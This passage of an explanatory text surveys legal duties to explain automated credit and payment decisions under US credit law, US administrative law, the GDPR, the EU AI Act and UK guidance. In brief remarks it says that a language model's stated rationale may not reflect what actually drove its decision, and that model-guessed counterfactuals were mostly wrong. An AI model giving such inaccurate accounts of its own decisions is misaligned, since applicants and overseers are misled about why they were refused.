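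The official commentary on the regulation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose the reasons even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan, according to a passage that the trade group CDIA quotes.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, but the commentary doesn't allow a lender to simply tick the closest one. For example, some lenders count references from banks and ignore those from finance companies. Their letters should give the reason as "insufficient bank references", not the form's "insufficient credit references", because an applicant who read the latter might get a finance company reference that the lender would ignore. The commentary passage is still in CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulations, last checked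 for updates on 24 August 2026.

A language model that has to pick from a fixed list could make the same mistake, because it may choose an entry even when none fits. Huynh and colleagues' sentence plans for a refused credit card avoid this by taking the reason from the record.

Under the CFPB's text, a lender that tells someone it would not approve a mortgage because of a bankruptcy in their record has denied an application and has to send a notice. A bank probably has to send one too if its agent looks at a customer's file and writes such a sentence in a chat with them. A careless remark in that chat, such as "may be fraudulent", could then become evidence of why the bank refused.

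The bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders have to give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are so complex that they struggle to identify those reasons. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a ticked reason is enough only if it is specific and was a principal reason for the refusal.

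Neither circular is safe to cite today. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It has also archived the 2023 circular, although archiving alone doesn't prove withdrawal. The withdrawal may mean that the bureau is less interested in enforcing the rules against algorithmic lenders, but it doesn't change the lenders' duty, because that duty comes from the statute, the regulation and the commentary. Applicants can also sue under the statute themselves.

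For consumer loans, Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the application, the written information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant.

### Reasons supplied afterwards

Under US administrative law, a court judges an agency's order on the reasons the agency relied on when it made the order. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Commission based its order on general principles of fairness that it believed courts had developed, but the Supreme Court found that those principles didn't forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers also argued that its experience of such companies justified the order, but the Court refused to uphold the order on a ground that the Commission had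 not relied on.

*DHS v. Regents* (2020) concerned DACA, a programme that protected from deportation people who had come to the United States as children. In 2017 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security ended it, saying it was unlawful. After a court asked for a better explanation, a new head of the department added policy reasons in 2018. The Supreme Court refused to consider them because they had little to do with the original reason. The department could explain its original reason more fully, or it could make a new decision with new reasons and follow the procedures for one. The Court said that people need to know which reason to answer, and that judges shouldn't have to review a decision while the reasons for it keep changing.

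Justice Kavanaugh disagreed. He argued that the rule was meant to stop lawyers from making up reasons in court, not to stop the responsible official from giving a fuller account. A company could make the same argument for letting a senior manager add reasons to an agent's decision. That argument has some force if the manager really is reconsidering the decision, but then the company should record a new decision.

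The analogy works well for a rule-based controller. D-1047 shows that the controller held the payment under PAY-7. Suppose an accountant notices a week later that the invoice is a duplicate. That may be a good reason to keep holding the money, but the company should record it as a new decision, with its own number and date, and leave D-1047 unchanged. The Commission did much the same after it lost. It issued a new decision with the same result, based on its own experience, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

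For the language model that proposed the payment, the analogy is much weaker. When an agency issues an order with reasons, judges normally treat those reasons as the basis of the order and don't investigate what the officials were thinking. One exception is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that it was contrived. The presumption makes sense for an agency because officials formally adopt the reasons and have to answer for them. A model's rationale has no such standing. Even if it was written at the time of the decision, and so passes the test of timing, it may not have influenced the decision.

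The rule also binds government agencies, not private companies, and part of its purpose is to stop judges from making policy choices that Congress gave to an agency. A private company can adopt the rule's discipline about dates without the rest of the doctrine.

### A ten-euro phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court that handled the case saw clear signs that this information was false. If so, the agency had explained a favourable assessment to her, although the operator had refused her because of an unfavourable one.

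An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining.

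Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one she received, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it reached the real one.

Following that suggestion, an automated lender might write, "We would have approved the loan if your income had been €200 a month higher." The company should get the figure by replaying the decision rather than by asking a model to guess it, since such guesses were mostly wrong in tests by Kong and colleagues.

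Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from telling the customer more. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information it says is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court also found that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A lender can therefore ask to keep its approval limits confidential, but it can't refuse to give any explanation on the grounds that those limits are secret.

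(The GDPR calls the organisation that decides how to use personal data the "controller". This has nothing to do with the software that checks an agent's actions.)

The right covers people, not companies, and mainly applies when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects. A company doesn't necessarily avoid the rule by putting a clerk at the end of the process. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (2023), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's recommendation that a clerk approves every time.

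### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers logs in Article 12 and explanations in Article 86. As adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These include the times of each use and the input data that led to a match. On this wording, an agent that assesses loan applications could probably comply without logging the result of each rule, even though anyone explaining a refusal would need those results most.

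Article 12 doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the new dates apply to companies that use these systems as well as those that make them. The duty to keep the logs for at least six months is also postponed.

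Article 86 gives people the right to ask a company for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision that affects them and the main elements of that decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The company must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR will often come first. But it also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI, which the GDPR's rule may not.

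The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) gave it as 2 August 2026. The manual predates the Omnibus, but FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general application date has not moved, and the Omnibus doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. The article therefore appears to be in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until then, a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

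If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this limit also applies to Article 86, so a bank that introduces a credit agent in November 2027 could avoid the duty as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Lawyers will probably argue about whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant change.

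A court in Sofia has asked what Article 86 entitles a consumer to know (Official Journal's *YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). In December 2025 the Court of Justice rejected a second request, in a dispute between the same parties, because it contained too little information (Court of Justice of the EU's *YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). EU Law Radar describes another request, about whether it is enough for an expert to have verified the AI's result. It would be odd if that were enough, since an expert can confirm that a refusal was correct without telling the applicant why it happened. The consumer group BEUC wants a stricter test, arguing in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

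Article 86 also sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. If a company deletes its logs after the minimum six months and an applicant asks in month seven, the company may have no records left to explain the decision. The decision record should therefore be kept for at least as long as people can realistically dispute the decision, even if the company deletes the longer execution trace sooner.

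### Six kinds of explanation in the United Kingdom

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance describes six types of explanation. Suppose that the supplier in the held payment is a sole trader, so that the payment data concerns a person:

| Type | Question | What the record of the held payment contains |
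|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did the system decide this? | PAY-7 and the missing confirmation |
| Responsibility | Who is responsible, and who can review the decision? | Nothing |
| Data | Which data did the system use, and how? | The date of the change and the empty confirmation log |
| Fairness | Did the system treat this person fairly? | Nothing, because this requires comparison with other cases |
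| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable is the system? | Nothing, because this requires test results |
| Impact | How does the decision affect the person? | Only that the payment had not gone out |

A single record can answer the questions about rationale and data quite well, but it is of little use for the others. Better logging of D-1047 would identify the responsible person, but it could not show whether the controller holds some suppliers' payments more often than others'.

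The guidance also separates process-based explanations from outcome-based ones. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation designed and ran the system properly, for example by describing who approved PAY-7 and how engineers tested it. An outcome-based explanation tells the supplier why this payment is on hold. A company can have excellent paperwork about its process and still be unable to explain a single outcome. ("Process" here means governance. An explanation that is faithful to the process, in the sense used for agents, would count as outcome-based.)

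The guidance is non-binding and partly out of date. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrites the UK's rules on automated decisions, and the regulator put the guidance under review when the Act became law. The new rules allow organisations to automate decisions in more circumstances. For significant decisions, organisations must still give people information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

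### What each regime owes to whom

| Regime | Affected person | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The principal reasons, taken from factors the lender actually considered | The records behind the refusal, for at least 25 months in consumer cases | Evidence, if the applicant sues, that the notice was accurate |
| US administrative law | Usually a brief statement of the grounds for refusing an application | No separate duty | The reasons and the record from the time of the decision |
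| GDPR | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied | Any information it needs, including trade secrets | The disputed information, so that it can decide what the person may see |
| AI Act | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Access to the logs of high-risk systems, once those rules apply | No special duty in Articles 12 or 86 |
| UK data law and guidance | Information about the decision and a way to contest it | Evidence that the organisation complied | The same, in a dispute |

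US credit law requires the stated reasons to come from the factors the lender used, so of the four approaches it most clearly favours deriving the explanation from the record. A lender that reconstructed a plausible reason afterwards could give one it had not used, which is the risk the commentary warns about with the "closest" box on a form.

The GDPR allows more reconstruction, but only in how the explanation is presented. Dun & Bradstreet could use simple words, leave out most of the steps and describe what would have changed the result, provided the explanation reflected the calculation it had actually applied. The UK guidance goes a little further and accepts supplementary tools that approximate how a complex model reached a result. These approximations need to be labelled so that applicants don't mistake them for the real calculation.

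Checkable claims are more useful to regulators and courts than to applicants. The Court of Justice rejected the algorithm alone as an explanation for the customer, but an authority that has to verify what the company told her may need the algorithm and its inputs.

None of these regimes treats an agent's own account as sufficient. That includes the *Chenery* rule, under which judges assess an agency by the reasons it gave, because the officials who adopt those reasons are responsible for them.

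### Less and more than the rule against invented reasons

In some respects the law requires less than the rule against invented reasons. For most business decisions it requires no explanation. Even Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, as America's Credit Unions points out. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. That may be true for a credit score with dozens of small influences. But if five rules each block a loan, a letter listing only four would fail Arunkumar V's test of recourse, although it might well satisfy Regulation B.

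When the law requires the reason "actually" considered or applied, it isn't enough for the stated reason to match the record. Suppose a lender's record gives short employment as the reason for refusing an applicant, but a software fault had put the applicant's length of residence in the employment field. A summary of the record would follow the rule against invented reasons, but the notice to the applicant would still be wrong.

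Lenders also can't satisfy Regulation B by honestly stating that the reason is missing. A lender that wrote "the controller did not record a reason" in a notice would be admitting that it had failed to give one.

This makes it hard to let a language model decide on credit by itself. The lender would have to state the principal reasons for a refusal, and neither the model's rationale nor repeated runs can reliably establish them. A safer design uses the model only to extract facts from the application, such as income and length of employment, which a person can check against the documents. Explicit rules then make the decision, and the lender can take the reasons for the refusal notice from the results of those rules.
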